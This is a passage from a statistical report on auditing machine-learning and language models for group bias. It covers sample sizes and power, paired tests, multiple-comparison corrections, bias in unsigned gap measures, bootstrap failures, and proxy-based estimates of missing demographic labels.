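The 170 women therefore provide about as much information as 64 women drawn at random. A random sample of 400 profiles would have contained about 50 women, so the name proxy helped much less than the raw count suggests.

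Wrong group labels shrink the measured gap, and the number of examples needed to detect it grows with the square of the factor by which it shrinks. When 10% of the surgeons' labels are swapped at random, the 16.5-point gap appears as 9.7 points, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many examples.

### Does a 5-point gap really take 11,903 examples?

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, arrives at much larger numbers. One case is a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. Ethayarajh calculates that a researcher needs at least 11,903 examples to claim with 95% confidence that this system is biased. That is 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, which has 3,160 examples and was then the largest dataset for testing this bias.

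The calculation treats every example as a small estimate of the gap. With two equal groups, an error on one group contributes +2, an error on the other contributes −2, and a correct answer contributes 0. The average of these contributions is the measured gap. Bernstein's inequality, a general result about averages, limits the probability that the measured gap is more than t away from the true one:

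probability ≤ 2 × exp(−n t² / [2σ² + (2C / 3γ) × t])

Here n is the total number of examples, σ² is the variance of the contributions, C is the largest possible cost of an error (1) and γ (gamma) is the smaller group's share (0.5). Setting t to the measured gap of 0.05 and the probability to 5% gives

n > [2σ² + (2C / 3γ) × t] × ln 40 / t²

Ethayarajh assumes the largest possible variance, which is (C/γ)² = 4. The result is (8 + 0.067) × 3.689 / 0.0025, or 11,903.

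This assumption is far too pessimistic. The variance can be 4 only if every contribution is +2 or −2, so the system must be wrong on every sentence and there is no gap between the groups. With more realistic error rates of 10% and 15%, the squared contribution is 4 for 12.5% of the sentences and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.5. Subtracting the square of the 0.05 gap leaves a variance of 0.4975. The same bound then requires about 1,570 examples, half as many as WinoBias contains.

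An ordinary 95% confidence interval, based on the normal distribution, needs even fewer. With the same error rates, it excludes zero once the dataset has about 670 examples:

1.96² × 2 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² = 668

Bernstein's inequality holds for samples of any size, without assuming a normal distribution, but it gives wide intervals. Ethayarajh tested these intervals on MultiNLI by treating genres such as fiction and government documents as the groups and comparing how often human annotators disagreed with the official label. The 95% intervals contained the true difference every time, even with only 100 examples, whereas intervals of the right width would have missed it about 5% of the time.

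None of these figures gives the power of a test, which is how often an audit would find a true gap of a given size. Ethayarajh asks whether a gap that someone has already measured could be due to chance. If the true gap is 5 points and the auditor collects 670 examples, the measured gap will fall below 5 points about half the time, and the interval will then usually include zero, so the power is only about 50%.

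| Calculation for a 5-point gap | Examples in total |
|---|---|
| Bernstein bound, largest possible variance | 11,903 |
| Bernstein bound, error rates of 10% and 15% | 1,570 |
| Normal interval excludes zero, same error rates | 670 |
| 80% power, same error rates | 1,370 |

Ethayarajh concludes that the bias datasets of the time were too small to establish bias "except in the most egregious cases". For WinoBias, this is true only under the extreme assumption about variance. When accuracies are near 90%, its 3,160 examples give 80% power to detect a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, even if the auditor ignores that its sentences come in matched pairs.

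### Matched pairs need fewer texts

Many recent bias tests for language models change only the name, pronoun or stated identity in a text and compare the two results. Each text then serves both groups, and no one has to find out a real person's gender or race. For yes-or-no results, researchers often use McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs in which the two results differ. If q is the share of such pairs, the required number of pairs is roughly

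n = 7.85 × q / d²

If 10% of pairs differ, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 314 pairs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for numerical ratings. The smallest detectable difference is 2.80 × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and n is the number of pairs.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, compared how many questions paired and separate samples require, using 40 pairs of language models that had answered the same benchmark questions. The formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test (range 1.33 to 5.39). The difference is larger when the two sets of results are more strongly correlated. The paper compared models rather than groups, but the statistics are the same.

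Swapping gendered words measures only how a model responds to those words, so it can miss gaps that an audit of real people's texts would find. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she", the predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of biographies, depending on the model. If a developer deletes those words from the input, both versions of a biography become identical and the measured difference is zero. Yet large TPR gaps remained in some occupations even for models trained without these words. To find such gaps, an auditor needs texts about real women and men, and so needs the larger number of labelled examples required to compare separate groups.

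Even paired tests are often too small. Alseelawi and Aljumaily planned to use 30 pairs to test whether models refuse requests about one group more often than another. They assumed that the model would refuse exactly one request in 30% of the pairs, which gives nine informative pairs. For the test to have 80% power, 91% of the refusals in those nine pairs would have to fall on the same group. They increased the number to 50 pairs, which lowers the required share to 84%, but the test can still reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more in the refusal rate. They also decided not to test any subset with fewer than 25 pairs.

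*Contaminated Collaboration*, a 2026 study of gender bias in student essays written with a language model's help, had about 20 essays per gender in each condition, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations. With a neutral model, the measured difference was 0.22 standard deviations and not statistically significant, according to the study because of low statistical power rather than an absence of bias. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 320 essays per gender.

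### Testing many groups or classes

Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a model has no gap in any of 28 occupations and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 76%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 28 occupations, this roughly doubles the number of examples needed per occupation.

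*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) faced this problem on a larger scale. It tested whether changing one attribute in a job, loan or university application changed a language model's decision, and typically tried 30 to 190 attributes per model. With 800 pairs, a fifth of which get differing decisions, the smallest detectable gap is 4.4 points at the 5% significance level but 6.5 points at the 0.1% level, which is closer to the level needed for so many tests. Most of the biases it reports are between 2 and 5 points, so it used up to 2,500 pairs per attribute.

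### What 200, 1,000 or 5,000 examples can reveal

A small audit set is enough to detect gaps as large as those Orgad and Belinkov found in tweets after debiasing with BLIND. The root-mean-square gap in true positive rate was about 24 points. If a model recognises 88% of the positive tweets in one dialect and 64% in the other, about 46 positive tweets per dialect give 80% power to detect the difference. The normal approximation is rough with so few examples, and an exact test needs about ten more per dialect.

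But DeBERTa's 24-point figure combines gaps of roughly 33 and 7 points for the two sentiments. Detecting the 33-point gap would take about 25 tweets per dialect (at 90% and 57%, for example), while detecting the 7-point gap would take about 570 (at 80% and 73%). An audit set sized to detect a 24-point gap would therefore probably miss the smaller one.

The biographies require more labelled examples. After BLIND, BERT had an RMS TPR gap of 13.7 points across 28 occupations. Detecting a gap of that size in one occupation, at TPRs of 85% and 71.3%, takes about 140 women and 140 men. Doing this for every occupation takes about 7,800 biographies, or about 15,600 with a Bonferroni correction. A company with a small budget would do better to test only the few occupations where a gap would cause the most harm.

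The next table shows the smallest gap, in percentage points, that an audit set can detect with 80% power in a single test at the 5% level. It assumes that the model is right on 90% of examples from the better-served group and that any rare group is the worse-served one.

| Composition of the audit set | 200 examples | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples count, equal groups | 15 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
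| All examples count, one group is 10% | 31 | 12 | 4.6 |
| TPR of a class that is 10%, equal groups | 51 | 22 | 8.7 |
| TPR of a class that is 10%, one group is 10% | too few | 45 | 18 |

The first row also applies to TPR gaps if every example belongs to the class being tested. The largest gaps in the table are approximate because they are based on very few people. When both the group and the class are rare, a random sample of 200 would contain about two people from that group in that class.

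How the auditor chooses the examples can therefore matter more than how many there are. An auditor can detect a smaller gap with 200 surgeons, half of them women, than with a random sample of 1,000 texts in which surgeons make up 10%. With 1,000 examples from one occupation, an auditor can detect a gap as small as about 6 points. If the 1,000 examples are spread over five occupations, the smallest detectable gap in each is about 15 points, or 19 points after correcting for five tests.

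## Can a small set mislead about the gap, or about the benefit of debiasing?

A small audit set can show a large gap for a model that has none. It can also hide a real improvement, or suggest a false one, when an auditor compares a model before and after debiasing. Both problems get worse when the measure leaves out which group a gap disadvantages, as most summary measures do.

### How a fair model can seem biased

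Suppose a model recognises exactly 80% of the women and 80% of the men in each of the 28 occupations in De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies. An auditor tests it on 1,000 biographies, spread evenly over occupations and genders, so each combination has about 18. The model has no gap, but chance makes the measured TPRs of women and men differ. The standard error of the gap in one occupation is

√((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 17.9) = 0.134, or 13.4 points

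Averaging the gaps with their signs mostly cancels these errors, because about half favour women and half favour men. The average over 28 occupations will usually lie within 5 points of zero. The RMS TPR gap squares each gap before averaging, so −13 counts the same as +13 and the errors don't cancel. Its expected value for the fair model is about 13 points. BERT had an RMS TPR gap of 13.6 points on biographies in Orgad and Belinkov's much larger test, so the auditor could easily conclude that the fair model is as biased as BERT.

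With 10,000 biographies, the fair model's expected RMS TPR gap is still about 4 points. Random samples do worse than evenly spread ones. A random 1,000 biographies would include about 34 surgeons, five of them women, so the standard error of the surgeon gap would be around 19 points.

Reporting only the largest gap makes the problem worse, because it selects the occupation with the most extreme sampling error. For the fair model, the largest of the 28 gaps averages about 30 points with 1,000 biographies and nearly 10 points with 10,000.

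Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group and the average distance from the mean. They simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model can therefore seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age groups, even if its true performance varies equally across both.

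### Subtracting the noise

For one of these measures, the variance of performance across groups, Lum and colleagues give an exact correction. Each group's measured performance is its true performance plus a random error. When the auditor squares the differences between groups, the errors contribute their own squares, which are never negative:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups

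The auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. The squared standard error of a group's measured accuracy Y is about Y(1 − Y)/n, where n is the number of examples from that group. If the subtraction gives a negative number, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954 to combine results from different experiments.

The same reasoning applies to the RMS TPR gap:

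corrected gap = √(measured RMS² − average squared standard error of the gaps)

The invented table of surgeons, nurses and professors at the start of this report has 200 women and 200 men per occupation and an RMS TPR gap of 11.1 points. Its mean squared gap is 124.1 and its squared standard errors average 15.8, so the corrected gap is √(124.1 − 15.8), or 10.4 points. With only 20 people of each gender per occupation and roughly the same percentages, the squared standard errors would average 158, which is more than the measured mean squared gap, so the corrected gap would be zero.

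The correction removes the upward bias but not the random error. In audits of the fair model with 1,000 biographies, the corrected gap will be zero about half the time and above 7 points about 15% of the time. Setting negative results to zero also makes the average slightly too high again.

A simpler remedy is to leave out small groups. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) gave each group its own decision threshold, a common way of debiasing a finished model, and tested the result on eight tasks with tabular data. Debiasing seemed to fail in five of the 14 combinations of model and task that had a large initial gap. Each of the five succeeded after Narla either excluded small groups or chose the thresholds on separate data. But Lum and colleagues object that excluding small groups may further marginalise people who are already marginalised,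 since nobody then checks how the model treats them.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The *bootstrap* is a common way to estimate how uncertain a result is. The auditor draws many new samples from the audit set, with replacement, recalculates the measure on each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This usually works well for a signed gap, but it can fail badly for a measure that drops the sign.

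The bootstrap overstates the gap because it treats the audit set as if it were the population. It counts chance differences between groups as real, and each new sample it draws adds more. For the fair model and 1,000 biographies, the gap is about 13 points in the audit set and about 19 in the new samples. The 95% range would run from roughly 14 to 22 points, which excludes the true value of zero and may even exclude the gap measured in the audit set.

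Shao and colleagues' results for H-SAL may include an example of a small set misleading. The average gender gap on Stack Overflow before debiasing was 0.3 points, which is outside its resampled range of 0.5 to 6.6.

Subtracting the noise once from each new sample is not enough, because each contains two layers of it. Lum and colleagues calculate that a group's performance in a bootstrap sample has a variance of

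2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

where p is the group's true performance. This is almost twice the usual p(1 − p)/n. Their "double-corrected" method subtracts an estimate of this larger amount. They tested it on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations.

| True performance and group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
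|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 80% in every group, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 10% to 90%, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| From 10% to 90%, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Real data can lead to the same mistake. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, then compared TPRs by race and by age. The uncorrected bootstrap intervals excluded zero, which would suggest that the model's TPR differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The oldest of the eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

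### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests every occupation separately needs to limit false alarms. The *p-value* of a test is the probability that a model with no real gap would show a gap at least as large as the one measured. Flagging every occupation with a p-value below 5% produces too many false alarms across 28 tests, and there are two common ways to be stricter.

The Holm method limits the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of even one false alarm. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/28, the next with 5%/27, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction, which uses 5%/28 throughout, but it can detect more gaps.

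The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false. It ranks the 28 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 5% × k/28. It then finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and flags that occupation and every one ranked before it. In the invented example below, the other 23 p-values are all above 5%.

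| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00179 | 0.00179 |
| 2 | 0.0018 | 0.00185 | 0.00357 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.00192 | 0.00536 |
| 4 | 0.0060 | 0.00200 | 0.00714 |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.00208 | 0.00893 |

Without any correction, the auditor would flag five occupations. Bonferroni flags one, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four.

The right method depends on the purpose of the audit. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that wrongly declaring a model fair to a group does more harm than wrongly flagging a problem. They therefore control the family-wise error rate when they certify groups and the false discovery rate when they flag them. They applied the flagging method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, to find groups with a false positive rate at least 5 percentage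 points above average. Limiting the false discovery rate to 10%, they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, not only young African Americans. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses Benjamini-Hochberg to flag groups. Both papers prove their guarantees for large samples in which no group is vanishingly small, so an auditor with only a few people per group can't rely on those guarantees.

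Testing only the largest gap does not avoid the problem of multiple comparisons, because the auditor had to look at all the gaps to find it. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of an automated content moderation system, highlights the largest gap between any two groups but tests every pair and applies the Holm method. It calculates false positive rates from truly safe items only, because only those can be false positives.

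A single test of the RMS TPR gap on 1,000 evenly spread biographies is enough to detect whether a model has a gap in any occupation, but 1,000 is far too few to identify which occupations have one. With a sample of this size, the fair model's measured gap exceeds 16.3 points only 5% of the time. A model with a true RMS TPR gap of 13.7 points would have a measured gap of about 19 points on average and would exceed this threshold about 90% of the time.

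For an uneven sample, the auditor can find the threshold by shuffling the gender labels within each occupation several thousand times and recalculating the RMS TPR gap each time. Shuffling breaks any link between gender and errors, so the recalculated gaps are due to chance alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) uses a related method to control the family-wise error rate across 738 combinations of identity attributes, each represented by at least 50 invented personas.

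Even when a small audit set correctly flags a gap, it is likely to overestimate the gap's size. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain that tests with low power exaggerate the differences they find. Suppose a model is right on 90% of one group and 85% of another, and the audit set has 100 examples from each. A measured gap is statistically significant only if it exceeds 9.1 points. The audit will find a significant gap less than a fifth of the time, and when it does, the measured gap will average about 12 points, more than twice the true one. According to Ferrara and colleagues, ignoring sampling error also leads auditors to overlook small but significant gaps in large groups.

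### Testing both models on the same texts

To find out whether debiasing helped, the auditor has to compare the gaps before and after it. This involves four TPRs, one per group for each model, each with its own sampling error. Testing both models on the same texts reduces the combined error, because a text that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. In this invented example, the audit set contains 200 female and 200 male surgeons.

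| Group | Original model right | Debiased model right | Only original right | Only debiased right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 120 | 130 | 5 | 15 |
| Men | 150 | 146 | 6 | 2 |

The gap falls from 15 points to 8. Both models were tested on the same people, so only the 28 people on whom their results differ add to the uncertainty, and the 95% confidence interval for the 7-point fall is 2 to 12 points. If each model had been tested on a separate sample, the interval would be −6 to 20 points, so debiasing might have made the gap worse. The interval for the change is needed to show that the gap fell. It is not enough that the 15-point gap is statistically significant on its own and the 8-point gap is not.

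Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of comparison for language models and gives the general formula:

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation

SE(A) and SE(B) are the standard errors of the two models' scores, and the correlation measures how much the models succeed and fail on the same questions. When comparing gaps, an auditor can use this formula to get the variance of the change in each group's TPR, then add the two variances.

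Pairing greatly reduces the number of labels needed. BLIND reduced BERT's RMS TPR gap on tweets by 2.7 points. Suppose an auditor wants 80% power to detect a fall of that size in the gap for a single class, and that both models have a TPR of about 80% for both groups. With separate samples, this takes

7.85 × 4 × 0.16 / 0.027² ≈ 6,900

examples of the class from each group for each model, or about 27,600 in total. With pairing, if the models' results differ on 10% of the texts in each group, it takes

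7.85 × 2 × 0.10 / 0.027² ≈ 2,150

examples from each group, or 4,300 in total. Both calculations assume that the gap disadvantages the same group before and after debiasing.

The 10% is a guess, and the required number of examples is proportional to it. If the results differ on 20% of texts, the auditor needs 4,300 examples per group. A developer can measure this rate beforehand on any texts with task labels, even without group labels. Card and colleagues found that models' agreement on one part of SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, almost perfectly predicted their agreement on another part. But the rate may differ between groups, since debiasing may change more answers for the disadvantaged group.

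Language models that generate text add another source of error because they may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example using HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If two models' results are treated as separate samples, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing their results question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

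Retraining the same model with different random settings may change its gap, so a paired test of two trained models shows only which of those two has the smaller gap. Showing that BLIND itself reduces bias requires training several models with it and several without it.

### When the errors in two gaps do not cancel

The upward bias in unsigned gaps does not necessarily cancel in a comparison, even though it affects both models. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows this by comparing repeatedly updated models with the original, unchanged model on the same examples. In one case, the unchanged model has a TPR of 50% for both groups, while the updated model has 50% for one group and 55% for the other, so updating increased the gap by 5 points. The table shows the results an audit would give on average, in percentage points.

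| Examples from the smaller and larger group | Upward bias, unchanged model | Upward bias, updated model | Average measured increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 8.93 | 4.79 | 0.86 |
| 100 and 400 | 4.46 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 1.99 | 0.04 | 3.05 |

The bias is largest when the true gap is zero, because the measured gap is then positive or negative equally often, and dropping the sign makes every error positive. When the true gap is large compared with the noise, the sign almost never changes, so dropping it has little effect. Pairing reduces the random error of the comparison but not the bias in either gap. Averaging over several periods does not remove the bias. In Ceross and Zhu's audits, the measured increase still averaged 3.05 points over ten periods.

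The same figures imply that a small set can understate the benefit of debiasing. If a method reduces a 5-point gap to zero, an audit with 25 and 100 examples will on average show a fall of only 0.86 points.

The bias can also create an apparent improvement where none exists. Suppose two models are perfectly fair, one with a TPR of 60% and the other with 90%. With 50 examples per group, their unsigned gaps will average about 8 and 5 points, because results near 90% vary less than results near 60%. On average, the more accurate model will seem to have a gap about 3 points smaller.

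Bootstrap intervals can also mislead about the size of a change, even when they get its direction right. With 500 and 2,000 examples in each of the ten periods, the usual 95% intervals contained the true 5-point increase in only 12% of 2,000 simulated audits. However, 58% of the audits correctly found an increase, and none found a decrease.

In other simulations, Ceross and Zhu compared three ways to construct the interval. The *percentile* interval is the usual range of resampled results. The *basic* interval flips that range around the original estimate, so it has the same width but a different position. The *reduced-size* interval is a basic interval made from smaller resamples. An audit was conclusive if the whole interval lay above 0.5 points, below −0.5 points or between those values. The table shows 2,000 audits of TPR gaps, with 1,250 examples in each of ten periods.

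| Interval | Contained the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.2% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.6% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Reduced-size | 78.6% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

Even with 12,500 examples per audit, the percentile method was inconclusive 96% of the time. The other methods were conclusive more often, but more than 10% of their conclusions were wrong, compared with 4% for the percentile method. In 13 audits, the basic intervals wrongly indicated a reduction in the gap when there was none. An auditor who tried all three methods and reported the most decisive one would make more mistakes. These simulations used simple statistical models instead of text classifiers, but the problem with unsigned gaps is the same for any model.

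With two groups, the auditor can avoid the bias by keeping the gap's sign. For example, the company auditing its surgeon classifier could define the gap as the TPR for men minus the TPR for women, and its estimate of how much the gap fell would be correct on average. For measures that combine many occupations, the auditor can correct the RMS TPR gaps from before and after debiasing, then compare them.

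Keeping the sign also shows whether debiasing has overshot. If a 15-point gap in favour of men becomes a 10-point gap in favour of women, the unsigned gap has fallen by 5 points but the signed gap by 25. Pairing makes the unsigned comparison less precise when the gap reverses direction like this. In Ceross and Zhu's simulations with gaps of these sizes, the correlation between the models increased the variance by about 50% when the gaps were in opposite directions and roughly halved it when they were in the same direction.

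Auditors should also report each group's results, since a gap can shrink because the better-served group does worse. In the example with 400 surgeons, 2 of the 7 points by which the gap shrank came from the debiased model recognising men less often. Ceross and Zhu found a more troubling case in US census data. Updating models that predict employment reduced the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When they weighted the records to represent the population, updating the models increased the gap by 0.5 points instead.

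### Examples used to choose a model cannot test it

A set can be large enough to choose a model but far too small to measure its gap. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on progressively smaller parts of the original tuning sets for Waterbirds (bird photographs) and CelebA (celebrity photographs). The table gives the final model's worst-group accuracy on separate test data.

| Share of the tuning set used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
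|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The paper's caption is probably wrong to say that the drop at one twentieth occurs on CelebA, because the numbers show it on Waterbirds. The main text agrees with the numbers, reporting success with 119 images for Waterbirds (a tenth of the set) and 993 for CelebA (a twentieth).

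The 119 bird photographs include very few from the smallest group. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training data, and the tuning set divides them equally between land and water backgrounds. If their share of the tuning set is similar, each of the two waterbird groups has about 14 images. A model that is right on 12 of 14 has a measured accuracy of 86%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 98%. A set this small therefore gives little information about how well the chosen model works.

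The chosen model's score on these images is also probably too high, because it is the best of many noisy scores. Liu and colleagues used the tuning set to choose the settings and when to stop training, which could last up to 300 passes through the data. They avoided this problem by measuring the final accuracy on separate test data with group labels, which a company with only one small labelled set cannot do.

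The same problem arises if a model fails an audit and its developer retrains it until it passes on the same examples. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes an extreme form, in which training directly reduces the measured gaps between many small groups. Much of each gap is noise, so the model fits the noise, which the paper calls "fairness overfitting". It proposes penalising a gap only when there is strong evidence that the gap is real.

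Splitting the labelled set between tuning and auditing solves the problem but makes the audit less sensitive. With 1,000 examples divided equally between two groups, and 90% accuracy on the better-served group, the smallest gap an auditor can detect is 5.9 points. Using half the examples for tuning raises that minimum to 8.7 points.

The labels may not help much with tuning anyway. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) repeated the Waterbirds experiment with a later method. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.8% with the full tuning set to 88.4% with a tenth of it and 86.2% with a twentieth. According to the paper, tuning on the full set without any group labels worked better than tuning on these smaller sets. But other methods depend heavily on group labels for tuning. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) explains that some settings make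 a debiasing method behave almost like ordinary training. These settings tend to have the highest overall accuracy, so a developer without group labels is likely to choose them.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) proposes a way to choose a model without group labels. The method first trains a deliberately biased classifier, then sorts the tuning examples by true task label and the biased classifier's prediction. With two classes this gives four subsets, and the developer chooses the model with the best average accuracy across them or the best accuracy on the worst one. If the biased classifier relies on gender, the women surgeons it misclassifies as nurses will be concentrated in one subset. Every group label can then be kept for the audit, but the method depends on the biased classifier having learned the bias that matters. Ghaznavi and colleagues tried to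 find such subsets from a model's predictions, and their approach worked on photographs but failed on text.

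## Can unlabelled text or better statistics make a small set go further?

Unlabelled text can make an audit set as informative as one several times its size, but only if a proxy predicts the missing demographic labels well. If two groups are equally common and the proxy guesses 95% of people's groups correctly, 400 labelled examples can be as informative as about 2,000. If the proxy is right 75% of the time, they are only as informative as about 530.

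Published methods address a shortage of either group labels or task labels. A company that has debiased an occupation classifier has few group labels but plenty of task labels, because it needed them for training. Several methods instead assume that task labels are scarce, as in a hospital that knows every patient's race but has to pay doctors to read the records and supply the diagnoses.

| Method | Label it takes to be missing | What it uses instead |
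|---|---|---|
| Proxy-based estimate | Group | Guesses about everyone in a large pool |
| Prediction-powered inference | Either | Guesses, corrected with the audit set |
| Bayesian calibration | Task | The model's own confidence |
| Semi-supervised estimation | Task | The model's confidence and other facts about each person |
| Size-adaptive test | Neither | Nothing |

### Guessing the groups in a large pool

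The simplest approach is to let a proxy, such as a classifier or language model, guess the group of everyone in a large pool, then compute the gap as if the guesses were true. A more accurate proxy does not necessarily give a better estimate. In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) trained several proxies to guess gender from US census records and used each to measure the TPR gap of a model that predicts high incomes. The true gap was 11.5 points.

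| Proxy | Gender guessed correctly | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | 12.0 |

The least accurate proxy came closest, while one that was about a point more accurate nearly doubled the gap.

The measured gap depends on which group the proxy mislabels. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to the model's, they multiply the true gap by a + b − 1, where a and b are the shares of recorded women and recorded men whose labels are right. This is why the surgeons' 16.5-point gap appeared as 9.7 points when 10% of each gender had the wrong label, or about 100 errors among 1,000 surgeons, 146 of them women. If another proxy also made 100 errors, but all by labelling women as men, the measured gap would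 be 14.8 points. The 46 recorded women would all be labelled correctly, and the 100 mislabelled women would barely affect the average for the 954 recorded men.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that when two groups are equally common among the positive examples, the best proxy with a given number of errors is the one that splits them most unequally between the groups. Their plots show the same pattern for groups of unequal size. So for a rare group, a proxy that misses some members is better than one that includes outsiders.

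This advice fails if the proxy and the model make related errors. Suppose a model recognises surgeons only when their biographies contain the word "trauma", and a proxy predicts "man" from the same word. If half of the women and half of the men use it, the true gap is zero. But the model recognises everyone the proxy labels a man and no one it labels a woman, so the measured gap is 100 points. Awasthi and colleagues prove that even the most accurate possible proxy can produce an error this large.

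*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses *quantification*, which estimates how common each group is within a set of people without guessing each person's group. Suppose 10,000 of 20,000 surgeons are women and the model recognises 15,000 surgeons. If the estimated share of women among those recognised is 46%, the model found 6,900 women and 8,100 men, a 12-point gap in recognition rates. Errors about individuals don't affect the estimate if they cancel out. But an estimate of 48% would have given a gap of only 6 points, so the estimated share has to be very accurate.

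### Using probabilities to bracket the gap

Many proxies give probabilities instead of definite guesses. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes a system for LinkedIn that uses such probabilities for race. An auditor can count someone with an 80% probability of being a man as 0.8 of a man and 0.2 of a woman. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), this weighting gives a biased result whenever the model's output still depends on group among people given the same probabilities by the proxy.

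*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) combines this weighted estimate with a second one, found by fitting a straight line to the model's success rate against the probability and taking the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%. In this invented example, the pool contains 2,000 surgeons.

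| Probability of being a man | Men recognised | Women recognised | Total recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 656 of 800 | 148 of 200 | 804 of 1,000 |
| 20% | 152 of 200 | 544 of 800 | 696 of 1,000 |

The auditor sees only the first and last columns. The weighted estimate of the gap is 6.5 points and the straight-line estimate is 18 points. The true gap is 11.6 points (80.8% minus 69.2%), between the two estimates.

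Apart from sampling error, the true gap must lie between the two estimates if two conditions hold. The first is that the model does better for men than for women with the same proxy probability of being male. The second is that, among people of the same gender, it does better for those with a higher probability. The true gap also lies between the estimates if both relationships are reversed, but if only one is, both estimates err on the same side of the truth. Checking these conditions requires the audit set.

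Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on models that predict voter turnout in six US states, using 150,000 records per state but the true race for only 1,500 of them. The two estimates, with their margins of error, always bracketed the true gap between Black and other voters. The ranges were on average 3.8 times narrower than those of an earlier method, which ran from about −50 to +50 points. A much smaller audit set might not reliably show whether the conditions hold.

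### Correcting the guesses with the audit set

One correction is to estimate a + b − 1 from the audit set and divide the proxy-based gap by it. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on a model that uses age and skill ratings to predict which football players earn high wages. They compared English and German players, using a proxy that guessed nationality from names with a 25% error rate. The true gap averaged 14 points. The uncorrected proxy estimate was off by 8.3 points on average, and an estimate from 100 players of known nationality was off by 8.4. Using those 100 players to correct the proxy estimate reduced the average error to 5.4 points.

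The correction assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the model's. This is plausible when one uses names and the other uses ages and ratings. In the census data, where the proxy and the model shared most of their inputs, the uncorrected estimate was more accurate than the corrected one. A proxy that uses the same biography as the occupation classifier probably has the same problem.

*Prediction-powered inference* does not need this assumption. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it as a way to combine a small set of true labels with a large set of machine-made predictions, however those predictions arose. For a gap, the calculation is

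estimated gap = proxy gap in the pool + (true gap in the audit set − proxy gap in the audit set)

The bracketed term measures how much the proxy misstates the gap. Suppose a company has 20,000 lawyers' profiles and asks another 400 lawyers, drawn at random from the same population, to state their gender.

| Lawyers | Women missed by the model | Men missed by the model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit set, true gender | 60 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 10 points |
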